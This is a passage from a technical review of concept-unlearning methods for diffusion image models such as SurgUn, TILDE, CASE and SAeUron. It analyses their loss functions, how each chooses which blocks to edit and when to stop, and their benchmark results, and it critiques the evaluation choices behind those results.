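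| | Error | Gradient with plain difference | Gradient with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: push away from birds | 0.10 | 0.63 | 6.3 |
| Start: pull towards distractors | 0.20 | 0.89 | 4.5 |
| Later: push away from birds | 2.00 | 2.83 | 1.4 |
| Later: pull towards distractors | 0.15 | 0.77 | 5.2 |

With the plain difference, the push away from birds starts out slightly weaker than the pull and ends up almost four times as strong. Training therefore pushes harder as the model gets worse at birds. With logarithms, the push starts out stronger than the pull, then fades to about a quarter of it once the model has lost the target.

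The two objectives differ even more when both errors share a latent. Set the target noise to 0 and let the distractor noises have mean $a$ and variance $v$. For a prediction $e$, the plain difference is $(e-a)^2 + v - e^2 = a^2 + v - 2ae$. If $a$ is positive, this decreases without bound as $e$ increases, so training has no minimum to reach. The version with logarithms has a minimum at $e = a + v/a$. With $a = 1$ and $v = 0.5$, the best prediction is 1.5, which is 0.5 past the distractor mean on the side away from the target.

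Ranjan and colleagues test versions of the loss with parts removed on SDXL, averaging UA, IRA and CRA for each attention block. The full loss does best for both objects and styles. Keeping only the push away from the target does worse in most blocks. Keeping the distractors but removing the logarithms also does noticeably worse, and Ranjan and colleagues report unstable suppression and more catastrophic forgetting in this case.

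They conclude that the logarithm enforces stable competition between the target and the distractors. The gradient suggests a simpler explanation, which is that raising an error without limit wrecks the model and the logarithm slows this down, whatever the other term contains. The comparison may also be confounded. If they ran the formulas as written, the version without logarithms used separate latents and the full loss used a shared one, so the logarithm wasn't the only difference.

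### One hundred distractors

The distractors fall into five categories: everyday objects (24%), landmarks (21%), nature and living things (19%), vehicles and motion (18%), and space and earth (18%). The 35 published examples include a clock, a cactus, a helicopter, Jupiter and a garden gnome. The set stays the same throughout training. Ranjan and colleagues argue that this keeps the competition steady, as in the conditions that produce lasting retroactive interference in people.

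Six of the published examples (dog, fish, jellyfish, sandwich, tower and tree) are also among the 20 objects in *UnlearnCanvas*, the benchmark they use to measure retention. If the target is "dog", a dog among the distractors would make the two terms of the loss work against each other, so the distractor set presumably has to change. For other targets, part of IRA comes from concepts whose pictures the model saw during unlearning. The adapter gets practice at denoising pictures of dogs, even though the training never links the word "dog" to them. The examples also include a gumball machine, which is one of five neighbours in their separate test of unlearning "gas pump".

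They compare this set with four alternatives on SDXL, keeping the loss and the location of the update the same.

| Distractors | How they are chosen | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-nearest | Concepts most similar to the target | Better retention within the domain, worse across domains |
| CLIP-farthest | Concepts least similar to the target | Stronger suppression, more harm to related concepts |
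| AdvUnlearn's retain set | Everyday captions that a language model judges unrelated to the target, with a new subset at each step | Strong suppression, poor retention |
| Kumari and colleagues' anchors | Anchors specific to each object or style, with a new subset at each step | Strong suppression, poor retention |
| SurgUn | 100 varied concepts, the same for the whole run | Strong suppression, highest retention |

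The CLIP results can be explained without a theory of memory. Training "bird" on pictures that look nothing like birds probably moves its output further away, while training on similar pictures continues to train the model on neighbouring concepts. The claim that changing distractors undermine unlearning rests on the results for the other two sets. But these sets also contain different concepts from SurgUn's, so the comparison can't separate the effect of changing the distractors from the effect of which concepts were chosen. SurgUn's own training must also use a changing subset unless every step processes all 100 distractors. A better test would compare the same 100 concepts under different sampling schedules.

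The experiment with smaller pools, mentioned earlier, covered objects on Stable Diffusion v1.5. It varied only the size of the pool and kept the balance between categories the same.

| Number of distractors | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA | 95% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| IRA | 78% | 80% | 84% | 92% |
| CRA | 59% | 65% | 74% | 87% |

Retention improves with every increase in the number of distractors, and the last 25 help more than any earlier batch. Returns would normally diminish, so either 100 distractors are still far too few or some of the differences are noise. Every UA value is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests a small test. Still, the 28-point rise in CRA is hard to attribute to noise alone. Ranjan and colleagues leave the search for the best set of distractors to future work.

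### What the target's prompt produces afterwards

If the distractors take over the prompt, the pictures it produces should show this. SurgUn's pictures spread over about 30 classes, while Ranjan and colleagues describe those from ESD and SalUn as collapsing into one or two. They take this contrast as a sign that SurgUn redistributes the target's representation instead of reassigning the prompt to a substitute, and they argue that it leaves no stable route back to the target.

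The figures "about 30" and "one or two" seem to measure different things. The diagram for 20 erased styles shows where each style's pictures ended up, and across all 20 there are 31 different destinations for SurgUn, 27 for ESD and 23 for SalUn. So "about 30" appears to cover all the erased styles together, while "one or two" presumably describes a single style. The methods may still differ in how widely they scatter each style, but showing that requires the same count for every method.

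The gap doesn't appear for objects. The corresponding diagrams show 17 destinations for ESD and 14 for SalUn, both on Stable Diffusion v1.5, and 13 for SurgUn on SDXL. Ranjan and colleagues write that objects erased with SurgUn on v1.5 frequently collapse towards a set of substitutes, though a larger one.

The objects also give a rough way to look for the distractors, since six of the distractors are classes in the benchmark. Five of the six appear among SurgUn's destinations on SDXL, but this is weak evidence that they have replaced the targets, because all six appear among ESD's destinations and ESD doesn't train on distractors.

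A wide spread could also come from damaged pictures. A classifier that has to choose one of 50 styles will assign a style even to a picture with no clear style, so ruined pictures could easily scatter over many classes. When SurgUn removes a combination such as "horse in Picasso style", Ranjan and colleagues cite the visibly degraded pictures as evidence that the target is gone. The good aesthetic scores they report are for prompts that name retained concepts.

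### Competition, or gradient ascent with a regulariser?

SurgUn can also be described in less psychological terms. It raises the model's error on pictures of the target, which is gradient ascent, one of the oldest ideas in unlearning. Gradient ascent alone tends to ruin the model, so researchers add a regulariser, an extra term that limits the damage. In SurgUn, ordinary denoising of 100 varied kinds of picture could act as the regulariser, and the logarithm could keep the ascent from getting out of control.

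The distractors may mainly protect the rest of the model, which would explain the results at least as well as competition does. It would explain why the size of the distractor set affects retention much more than forgetting, and why pushing away from the target without distractors gives a worse average score. Competition is also consistent with these results, but it doesn't clearly predict that weakening the competitors would mainly damage everything else.

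There is one real difference between SurgUn and ordinary regularised ascent. A normal retention term would train "candle" on candles, whereas SurgUn trains "bird" on candles, much as a volunteer in a word-list experiment learns a new response to an old cue. Whether this mismatch matters is an empirical question, and two experiments would go a long way towards answering it:

- Train on the distractor error alone, so that "bird" comes with candles and cheese but nothing pushes the model away from birds. If competition causes forgetting, this should be enough to make the model forget. Both of the reduced losses that Ranjan and colleagues tested keep the push away from the target.
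- Keep that push, but give every distractor picture its own correct prompt. If the model forgets as well and retains as much as before, the competition contributes nothing.

The claim is also about representations, but the evidence for it comes from pictures and a classifier's labels for them. A more direct test would record the activations for "bird" before and after unlearning. If competition from the distractors caused the forgetting, the activations should have moved towards those for candles and buildings, whereas gradient ascent might have moved them in a direction that corresponds to no particular concept. Until someone makes such measurements, "competition" is a reasonable name for how SurgUn sets up its training, but the results don't establish that it causes the forgetting.

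### Varied prompts instead of varied pictures

SurgUn varies the pictures and keeps the prompt fixed. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do the reverse in *A Concept is More Than a Word*. They argue that a keyword covers only a small part of a concept, so training on it alone misses other ways of asking for the target and damages concepts that share the keyword's features.

Their method, Diversified Unlearning, is an addition to existing methods. Where a method would train the target's prompt $c_e$ towards an anchor $c_a$, it adds the same context $c$ to both:

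$$\big\|\epsilon_\theta(c + c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(c + c_a)\big\|_2^2$$

For a horse, this could mean training "a horse crossing a river" towards "an animal crossing a river". Both prompts include the river, so the loss doesn't push the model to forget rivers. A language model writes the contexts, and Pham and colleagues keep only prompts that reliably produce the target, typically 20 per concept.

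This doesn't work for methods such as UCE that edit the cross-attention matrices directly, because removing the whole prompt's embedding also removes the context. For these methods, Pham and colleagues mix other embeddings into the target's tokens but keep 99.9% of the weight on the original. A larger share of the other embeddings badly damages retained concepts.

The table shows their results for removing the video-game character Mario. A vision-language model rated how closely each picture resembled the character in the prompt, on a scale that they convert to percentages. AP, AGE and ACE are more recent fine-tuning methods.

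| Base method | Resemblance to Mario (lower is better) | Resemblance of ten other characters (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 16.25 → 13.50 | 72.18 → 73.65 |
| UCE | 21.78 → 26.58 | 94.78 → 94.83 |
| AP | 12.70 → 8.60 | 73.95 → 74.35 |
| AGE | 11.03 → 6.00 | 70.83 → 71.05 |
| ACE | 0.28 → 1.05 | 89.15 → 91.23 |

Pham and colleagues call the differences for UCE and ACE negligible, but UCE's loss of 4.8 points is larger than ESD's gain of 2.75. All the effects on other characters are small. The effects on other celebrities are much larger when ten celebrities are removed at once. ESD's score rises from 31.7 to 46.2, while UCE's falls from 31.4 to 24.4. So varied prompts usually help methods that train on the model's output, but the results for direct edits are mixed.

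In a test with ESD, moderately detailed contexts gave the best balance, while very detailed ones weakened the erasure, probably because the target becomes a minor part of the picture. Varied prompts also miss some ways of describing the target. With AP, prompts that described Mario without naming him still scored 33.8 for resemblance, compared with 38.1 before erasure.

### Removing only part of the target

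A concept's name changes the noise prediction, and that change can include things worth keeping, such as Van Gogh's stars. In *CoreUnlearn*, Zhao, Zhang and Yin (2026) try to split the change into parts and remove only the part that matters for erasing the concept.

The method sorts the parts into four groups, by whether each part changes with the random starting noise and whether it changes with the text. The reasoning is that the essence of a concept should depend on the text but not on the starting noise, so a horse remains a horse whatever its pose.

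1. A small encoder turns the difference into four vectors, and a decoder turns these back into four components that add up to the original.
2. The encoder also processes a version with different starting noise and a version with altered text.
3. Training swaps vectors between versions. If a vector is supposed to be independent of the starting noise, for example, swapping it with its counterpart from the other noise shouldn't change the reconstruction.
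4. Fine-tuning then changes the cross-attention weights so that the component that depends only on the text moves away from its original value, while the other three stay put. It stops once this component has moved by 3% of the size of the whole difference.

On ten object classes, the original model draws the named object in 90.5% of pictures. After unlearning, this falls to 9.4% for the target and 87.8% for the other nine. With the same extra term to protect the empty prompt, ESD gives 15.2% and 83.8%, and the method of Kumari and colleagues gives 7.2% and 82.9%. The advantage in retention over these two methods is a modest four to five percentage points.

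The split probably doesn't isolate what is specific to horses. Zhao and colleagues alter the text by adding random noise to the prompt's embedding, and at the published settings this noise is far larger than the embedding. A component that reacts to it distinguishes "horse" from gibberish, but not necessarily from "donkey". The test wouldn't reveal this problem because its ten classes, which include churches, parachutes and golf balls, have little in common.

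### Specifying what the finished model should draw

Most objectives say how to change the model and leave the end result open. George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, begin with the result instead. Their ideal is a model trained without the target, but since they can't train towards a model that doesn't exist, they define a substitute based on the original. Among all models that show the target rarely enough, they want the one whose pictures are distributed most like the original's. The solution is

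$$p^*(x\mid y) \propto p_{pre}(x\mid y)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}$$

Here $p_{pre}(x\mid y)$ is the original model's probability of generating image $x$ for prompt $y$, $E(x)$ measures how strongly the image shows the target, and $\beta$ sets the severity.

Suppose a prompt for a yellow cartoon animal produces Pikachu 60% of the time, a cat 30% and a duck 10%, and the exponential factor is 0.01 for Pikachu and 1 for the others. After rescaling, Pikachu appears 1.5% of the time, the cat 74% and the duck 25%. The cat is still three times as likely as the duck, because pictures without the target keep their relative frequencies. This also happens without anyone choosing a substitute for Pikachu.

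The target is harder to suppress when the prompt names it. If "Pikachu" produces Pikachu 99.9% of the time, the same factor only lowers this to 91%. A much harsher penalty can suppress it, but what the model then draws depends on the rare pictures in which it originally failed to draw Pikachu.

George and colleagues use CLIP to measure how much a picture resembles the target, and set $E$ to zero when the resemblance is below a threshold. They train with a GFlowNet method, which teaches a generator to produce each picture with probability proportional to a given weight, instead of producing only the best one. At each denoising step, the method estimates the final picture and pushes the model away from it if it scores above the threshold.

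The table gives some of their results on Stable Diffusion v1.5, as judged by a vision-language model. "Related" concepts are close to the target, such as Impressionism for Van Gogh. The DUO method trains on preferences between pictures.

| Method | Objects: forgotten | Related kept | General kept | Styles: forgotten | Related kept | General kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 74% | 58% | 79% | 55% | 81% | 84% |
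| Kumari and colleagues | 61% | 91% | 90% | 86% | 72% | 87% |
| DUO | 91% | 76% | 88% | 56% | 49% | 87% |
| TILDE | 97% | 72% | 86% | 88% | 76% | 84% |

TILDE forgets the most in this group and is the most consistent. For objects, though, DUO keeps slightly more than TILDE while forgetting slightly less. For styles, the older method of Kumari and colleagues comes within a few points of TILDE on every measure.

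George and colleagues also compare each unlearned model with one trained without the target, using FADE, a measure that is zero when the two models produce identical distributions. TILDE has the best score for styles, 130, but UCE is close behind at 138 even though it forgets the target only 29% of the time. A good FADE score is therefore weak evidence that a model has forgotten the target.

Their tests on Pikachu are more relevant to competition. Removing the threshold raised forgetting to 100% but cut related retention from 76% to 8%. Another variant kept the threshold and the penalty but trained the model only to avoid the penalty, without requiring it to keep the original proportions. It forgot Pikachu 98% of the time, compared with 99% for TILDE, but general retention fell from 88% to 33%. Both variants forgot Pikachu almost completely without pairing its prompt with distractors. The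 large differences were in retention, and they came from how the objective treated everything other than the target. SurgUn's distractors may well help for the same reason.

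## Choosing where to change the network and when to stop

The damage from unlearning depends on the objective, which weights training can change, and how long training runs. SurgUn changes a single attention block and keeps the best-scoring checkpoint. Ranjan and colleagues choose the block and the checkpoint by generating images for each option and comparing their scores.

### Searching for a block

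The search for a block goes as follows.

1. Freeze every attention block except one.
2. Train that block to unlearn a test concept with SurgUn's loss, saving checkpoints on the way, and keep the best checkpoint.
3. Generate pictures from prompts for the target and for retained concepts.
4. Compute UA and a retention score, which is the average of IRA and CRA.
5. Repeat for the other blocks and rank them all.
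6. Use the winning block for later targets of the same kind, with all the others frozen.

Some other methods choose which weights to change by how strongly each one affects the noise prediction. Ranjan and colleagues consider this unreliable, because the decoder is non-linear and a large change in the latent may barely show in the picture. Scoring finished pictures avoids this problem but takes more computation, so they run the search once per model, with shorter training and fewer prompts than usual. They tried all 16 blocks of Stable Diffusion v1.5 but only six of the 11 in SDXL, so one of the other five might work better.

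Ranking the blocks requires weighing UA against retention, since one block might give a UA of 99% with 70% retention and another 94% with 88%. SurgUn uses the Characteristic Objects Method (COMET), which first ranks a grid of hypothetical candidates, such as one with high UA and low retention. It then scores each real block based on the hypothetical candidates closest to it.

Ranjan and colleagues prefer COMET partly because nobody has to assign numerical weights to UA and retention. But COMET still requires a ranking of the imaginary candidates, which they leave to an algorithm that calculates weights from how much the scores vary and correlate. Both these weights and the grid depend on the observed scores, so adding one more block to the search could change how much retention counts against UA, even though they chose COMET for its stable rankings.

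### Many blocks can suppress the target

Many blocks could suppress the target, but only a few did so without much damage to other concepts. These few blocks are in similar places in each model.

| Model | Block for objects | Block for styles |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Middle block | Last attention block of the first upsampling stage that has attention |
| SDXL | Middle block | The equivalent block |
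| SANA | Transformer block 8 | Transformer block 9 |

(For styles in SANA, one passage gives block 12 instead. The chart of the search doesn't include that block, so 9 is probably right.)

The published variances suggest a weaker contrast between suppression and retention. They seem to describe the spread across blocks. If so, the standard deviations for objects are about 8.2 points for UA and 9.1 for retention on SDXL, 7.4 and 8.4 on Stable Diffusion v1.5, and 8.6 and 8.4 on SANA. Most blocks may still suppress the target well, but the choice of block affects UA about as much as it affects retention.

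### Where is the concept stored?

Ranjan and colleagues take this result as support for their premise that concepts are spread across the network. That would explain why so many blocks work, but a block could also learn to disrupt a concept that is stored elsewhere. For example, a block that had little to do with birds might learn during training to spoil the picture whenever the prompt contains the word "bird".

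The search therefore shows where training can block a concept, which may differ from where the model stores it. Researchers could test where a concept is stored by teaching the model an invented animal and then copying the changed weights into the original model, one block at a time. If copying one block were enough to produce the animal, that block would hold most of what the model had learned about it; otherwise, the knowledge would be spread across several blocks.

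*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) uses the same version of Stable Diffusion v1.5, fine-tuned on the benchmark's styles and objects. For styles, it intervenes at the same block as SurgUn, which suggests that this block does matter for style. For objects, it uses the block just before that one, while SurgUn uses the middle block, so objects seem to have more than one workable site. SurgUn's listed settings also give the middle block for all the robustness tests, one of which removes six styles in a row. If the list is accurate, the middle block can remove styles as well as objects.

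The middle of the U-Net is also where Wang and colleagues found high overlap for animals. If overlap at the edited layer determined the damage, the middle would be a poor place to remove an animal, and an early upsampling layer should be better for the cat, whose κ̂ there was less than half as large. SurgUn's search already produces a retention score for every block, so testing whether overlap predicts damage would only require measuring κ̂ at the same blocks, which would take fairly little compute.

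### When to stop

SurgUn trains for 1,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 25, for a total of 40. Checkpoint calibration scores a spaced-out subset for UA and retention, ranks them with COMET, and then searches the checkpoints near the top-ranked one. The second search is useful because the model can change abruptly. In the "flower" run on SDXL mentioned earlier, Ranjan and colleagues saw UA jump and retention drop between steps 300 and 400.

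The best stopping point depends heavily on the model. The last three columns of the table show retention when removing objects. The final column is the average of IRA and CRA in the paper's main results for the same task.

| Model | Best step, styles | Best step, objects | Without calibration | With calibration | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 100–200 | 100–200 | 74% | 87.5% | 94.2% |
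| SDXL | 100–200 | About 400 | 89% | 91% | 85.4% |
| SANA | 800–900 | 800–1,000 | 86% | 90% | 87.7% |

Calibration raised UA from 93% to 95% on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and left it unchanged on the other two models. Retention on v1.5 rose by 13.5 points, a large but plausible gain, because a model that is best at step 150 has another 850 steps in which to deteriorate by step 1,000. The gains of two and four points on the other models are harder to trust. For SDXL, the calibrated retention in the main results is lower than even the uncalibrated figure, and it is 5.6 points below the other calibrated figure, a difference larger than the supposed gain.

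Ranjan and colleagues suggest that SANA takes longer because its representations are spread more widely through the network. Step counts can't establish this because they aren't comparable between SANA and the other models. SANA has a different architecture and training objective, and its learning rate is twice as high. For some objects, SANA's best checkpoint is close to the end of the run, so longer training might have given a better one.

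Calibration may also bias the results, because it chooses a checkpoint for each target using the same measures that later judge the method. If the prompts are also the same, the chosen checkpoint will have scored best partly by chance. The other methods in the comparison probably didn't have this advantage. Except for SAeUron's, their object scores match those in Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), *SAEmnesia*, to the second decimal, so both papers presumably copied published results. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting scores on another would remove the bias.

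### The search concepts are also test concepts

The search for blocks, distractors and stopping points used three objects (butterfly, cat and tower) and three styles (Abstractionism, Byzantine and Crayon). All six are in the *UnlearnCanvas* test set.

The direct effect on the averages should be small. If tuning raised the scores for the three objects by ten points each, the average over 20 objects would rise by 1.5 points. For styles, the same boost would add 0.6 points to the average over 50. The effect could matter more in the test that removes six styles in a row, because two of the search styles, Abstractionism and Byzantine, are among the six. Reporting results without the search concepts would show how large the effect is and how well a block chosen on three objects works for the other 17.

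### Projecting out activations instead of text

A method can also confine its edit to certain directions in the activations. Closed-form methods such as UCE usually derive these directions from text embeddings, which stay the same throughout denoising. The output of a cross-attention layer also depends on the image being generated, so it varies between steps and layers. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026) describes CASE, a method that derives the directions from these outputs instead.

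For each target they take six short prompts, such as "a photo of Pikachu", and generate from ten random starting points over ten denoising steps. Averaging over the image gives 600 vectors per layer. A singular value decomposition finds the main directions in these vectors, and CASE keeps enough of them to cover 95% of the variation. It does the same for the concepts to retain. With $P_F$ for the projection onto the target's directions and $P_R$ for the projection onto the retained ones, it then changes the key and value matrices of every cross-attention layer:

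$$E = I - P_F(I-P_R),\qquad W_K \leftarrow E\,W_K,\qquad W_V \leftarrow E\,W_V$$

$E$ sets aside the part of a vector that lies in the retained directions, then subtracts the part of the remainder that lies along the target's directions.

When concepts overlap, the method preserves the part of the target that they share, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let the retained direction be (1, 0) and the target's direction (0.6, 0.8). $E$ leaves (1, 0) unchanged and turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0.216, 0.288), which is 36% as long. It would remove the target entirely if the two directions were at right angles and leave it unchanged if they were identical.

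The experiments fit this. With no retained prompts, CASE suppressed Pikachu strongly but badly damaged other characters. Adding retained prompts improved the other characters but gradually weakened the suppression.

Averaged over three cartoon characters, CASE lowers the rate at which the target appears from 85.5% to 7.7%, while the rate for nine other characters falls from 66.3% to 59.8%. UCE lowers the target's rate further, to 1.1%, but the rate for the other characters drops to 48.2%. Moon and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recognise prompts for the target. The classifier that used activation directions caught about five times as many unfamiliar target prompts as the one that used text directions, but this comparison doesn't count how many other prompts each flags by mistake.

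The protection of retained concepts is also incomplete. The directions come from attention outputs, which are mixtures of values, so applying $E$ to the value matrix makes sense. But the construction doesn't guarantee that the keys of retained concepts stay unchanged, so the edit could still alter which words an image patch responds to.

### Switching off sparse features

SAeUron inserts a sparse autoencoder after one attention block and leaves the diffusion model's weights unchanged. The autoencoder represents each activation vector as a combination of a few features out of thousands, then reconstructs the vector from them. Cywiński and Deja train it on activations from all 50 denoising steps, without specifying which concepts the features should represent.

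To find the features for a target, they compare how active each one is on prompts with and without it. If $\mu_i$ is the average activation of feature $i$ at a given step, then

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(\text{target})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{target})} - \frac{\mu_i(\text{others})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{others})}$$

A feature that accounts for 3% of all activation on horse prompts and 0.5% on other prompts scores 0.025. During generation, SAeUron multiplies the highest-scoring features by a negative number wherever they are more active than average. This pushes the activation away from the target instead of only removing the target's contribution. SAeUron leaves the other features unchanged.

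A concept may be spread over several features, so the user has to search for both the number of features and the strength of the push. SAEmnesia tries to put each concept into a single feature. It starts with a trained autoencoder, assigns each concept to its highest-scoring feature, and trains further with a reward for that feature when the concept is present, using labels taken from the prompts. It also penalizes object features and style features for being active together. The user can then remove a concept by reversing one feature, which reduces the search from 210 settings to seven.

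On the benchmark's objects, Cassano and colleagues report an average of 91.5% over UA, IRA and CRA, compared with 82.3% for SAeUron in their own run. But the scores that Ranjan and colleagues report for SAeUron average 90.0%, which would reduce the improvement from 9.2 points to 1.5.

Cassano and colleagues acknowledge that similar concepts within a group still interfere with one another. Their penalty separates objects from styles, but not cats from dogs. And because the reward applies only when a concept is present, only a general pressure towards sparsity discourages the "cat" feature from responding to dogs.

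Cats and dogs share their most active feature at ten denoising steps in SAeUron and ten in SAEmnesia. For this pair at least, assigning one feature to each concept didn't separate them. Two other fine-tuned versions had no such steps, but they performed worse overall, averaging only 79.9% and 85.5%.

### Choosing neurons at every step

SalUn also restricts fine-tuning to selected weights. It measures how strongly each weight affects the noise-prediction error for the target concept, selects the weights whose effect is above a threshold, and uses the same selection throughout training. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) found that the set of important neurons changes after every step, so a fixed selection soon goes out of date.

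Their method, TRuST, selects neurons afresh at each step and changes only those. It also measures importance differently, by how strongly a neuron in the cross-attention layers affects the CLIP score. Mansi and colleagues report that TRuST needs up to 22 times fewer steps than existing methods. The new measure seems to account for much of this, because selecting by noise prediction took more than five times as many steps as TRuST even when they updated the selection continually.

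The selection can change during training even if the concept doesn't move around the network. Once training has suppressed one neuron, its influence on the picture falls and others may pass the threshold. Each new selection can also add to the total number of neurons changed, so the whole edit may be less confined than any single step.

SurgUn chooses a block once and keeps it. This is compatible with what Mansi and colleagues report, since the important neurons could change from step to step while staying mostly within the same block.

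### The choices in order

The order matters because a later choice can't always repair an earlier one. For example, if changing a block damages everything else by the time the target disappears, no stopping point will remove the target and preserve the rest.

| Choice | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Which block or layers to change | Every checkpoint that removes the target also damages unrelated concepts |
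| Which weights, directions or features to change there | Unrelated concepts survive, but close neighbours disappear with the target |
| Which concepts to protect | The target returns as the list of protected concepts grows |
| How hard to push | Too weak: the target still appears at every checkpoint. Too strong: its prompt produces ruined pictures |
| When to stop | Too late: retention keeps falling after UA has levelled off. Too early: the last checkpoint is the best one |
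| Whether to reuse the settings | Scores fall for targets that played no part in the search |

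## What was forgotten and what was lost

Longer or stronger unlearning usually makes a model forget more of the target and lose more of everything else, so methods have to be compared on both forgetting and retention. Suppose one method has a UA of 95% and keeps 80% of the target's neighbours, and another has a UA of 90% and keeps 70%. The first is better on both. If the second kept 90% of the neighbours instead, neither would be better on both, and the choice would depend on how bad it is for the target to reappear. The methods that no other method beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier.

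Researchers often combine the scores into a single number, which can hide failures. Ranjan and colleagues sometimes average UA, IRA and CRA, which counts retention twice. A model that forgot nothing and drew every concept correctly would score about 67% on this measure. ESD scores 64% for removing objects on their benchmark, which is lower than the score of a model that forgot nothing.

Wang and colleagues report a "damage gap", CP minus NP, and treat a lower gap as better. For the horse, STEREO's gap is 12.3 points and ESD's is 15.9. STEREO scores better only because it also badly damaged the unrelated concepts, where its CP is 27% compared with ESD's 97%.

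### SurgUn on UnlearnCanvas

The table gives results that Ranjan and colleagues report for the 20 objects and 50 styles of *UnlearnCanvas*, in percent.

| Method | Objects: UA | Objects: IRA | Objects: CRA | Styles: UA | Styles: IRA | Styles: CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.15 | 55.78 | 44.23 | 98.58 | 80.97 | 93.96 |
| SalUn | 86.91 | 96.35 | 99.59 | 86.26 | 90.39 | 95.08 |
| SAeUron | 78.82 | 95.47 | 95.58 | 95.80 | 99.10 | 99.40 |
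| SurgUn (Stable Diffusion v1.5) | 95.36 | 93.16 | 95.24 | 97.79 | 90.25 | 95.83 |
| SurgUn (SDXL) | 92.00 | 88.28 | 82.50 | 96.96 | 89.21 | 95.86 |
| SurgUn (SANA) | 93.47 | 91.24 | 84.22 | 94.87 | 86.21 | 92.33 |

For objects, SurgUn on v1.5 has the highest UA of the eleven methods compared. The target still appears in about 5% of its images, compared with 13% for SalUn and 21% for SAeUron. ESD comes close on UA but loses about half of what it should retain. SalUn removes the target less often than SurgUn but retains more of the other concepts, especially across domains.

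SAeUron retains other styles better than SurgUn. When it removes one style, the model gets less than 1% of pictures in other styles wrong, while SurgUn's model gets almost 10% wrong. SAeUron's UA is only two points lower, so it would be the better choice for most users who want to remove a style, as long as nobody can switch off its autoencoder.

SurgUn's main strength is balance. On v1.5 it is the only method with all six scores above 90%, although using the same measures to choose a checkpoint for each target may have raised the scores somewhat. The advantage is smaller on the other base models. When SurgUn removes objects, CRA is only 82.5% on SDXL and 84.2% on SANA.

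### Concepts related to the target

Ranjan and colleagues also use the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark to test whether a model can still draw concepts related to the target. A model that has unlearned the English springer, for example, should still draw beagles. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Target | UCE | Kumari and colleagues | SalUn | ESD | SurgUn (v1.5) | SurgUn (SDXL) | SurgUn (SANA) |
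|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 0.903 | 0.806 | 0.707 | 0.451 | 0.704 | 0.960 | 0.732 |
| Parachute | 0.899 | 0.763 | 0.623 | 0.514 | 0.914 | 0.820 | 0.956 |
| Gas pump | 0.667 | 0.811 | 0.245 | 0.151 | 0.872 | 0.880 | 0.924 |
| English springer | 0.912 | 0.989 | 0.460 | 0.371 | 0.843 | 0.905 | 0.804 |
| Published average | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.508 | 0.371 | 0.833 | 0.905 | 0.854 |

The SurgUn paper says its method preserves related concepts best, but on Stable Diffusion v1.5 it averages 0.833, slightly below UCE's 0.845 and about level with the method of Kumari and colleagues. With only four targets, these three methods are effectively tied. SurgUn's best figure, 0.905, comes from SDXL, a different and larger base model. SDXL may have drawn beagles and altars better even before unlearning, and the scores aren't divided by the original model's scores.

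That figure also seems to be a mistake. The four SDXL scores average 0.891, and 0.905 is the score for the English springer alone.

The table doesn't measure forgetting, so a method that barely removed the church would score well in it. A separate test on ten well-known cartoon and game characters measures both forgetting and retention. It removes one character, then uses CLIP to score how well each picture matches the character in the prompt. SurgUn on v1.5 and AdvUnlearn both reduce the removed character's score to 0.166. The other nine characters average 0.309 with SurgUn but only 0.209 with AdvUnlearn, so SurgUn clearly does better on this test.

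Still, SurgUn changes the other characters' pictures more than some methods do. The change is 0.181 for SurgUn, 0.134 for MACE and 0.107 for SPM, a method that adds small adapters, as measured by LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to a person. MACE and SPM also leave far more of the target behind. A retained character can therefore remain recognisable even though the model no longer draws the same picture of it.

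### Thirteen methods and five targets

The comparison by Wang and colleagues, from September 2026, looks at close neighbours much more directly. They removed dog, bear, horse, cat and castle, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with each of thirteen methods. (SAeUron has no castle result, because its published features don't include castles.) Every model then received four families of prompts:

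- 100 direct prompts that name the target
- 100 to 235 indirect prompts that describe its usual context, using words that often appear with the target's name in web captions, such as "moat" and "drawbridge" for a castle
- 50 prompts for each of ten candidate neighbours, although only those that pass the activation test count towards NP
- 50 prompts for each of three unrelated controls

The original and unlearned models used the same random seeds. SurgUn was not among the thirteen methods.

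The next table gives the averages over the targets in percent, and the *UnlearnCanvas* object scores where they exist. CPE is a fine-tuning method that adds small gates to the attention layers and trains them not to affect other concepts.

| Method | UA | NP | CP | UA on UnlearnCanvas | IRA on UnlearnCanvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 | 94.31 | 39.35 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 85.1 | 98.7 | 23.25 | 95.57 |
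| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 | 92.15 | 55.78 |
| TRuST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 | – | – |
| EraseDiff | 79.4 | 73.4 | 95.8 | 86.67 | 94.03 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 | – | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 | – | – |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 | – | – |
| SAeUron | 78.4 | 59.0 | 89.2 | 78.82 | 95.47 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 58.8 | 89.1 | – | – |
| SalUn | 93.7 | 58.4 | 90.2 | 86.91 | 96.35 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 | 93.5 | – | – |
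| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 | – | – |

No method averages both a UA above 90% and an NP above 80%. STEREO almost always removes the target but preserves less than a fifth of the model's ability to draw the neighbours. UCE preserves 88.6% of that ability, but the target still appears in about one image in five. TRuST comes closest, with a UA of 94.2% and an NP of 76.4%.

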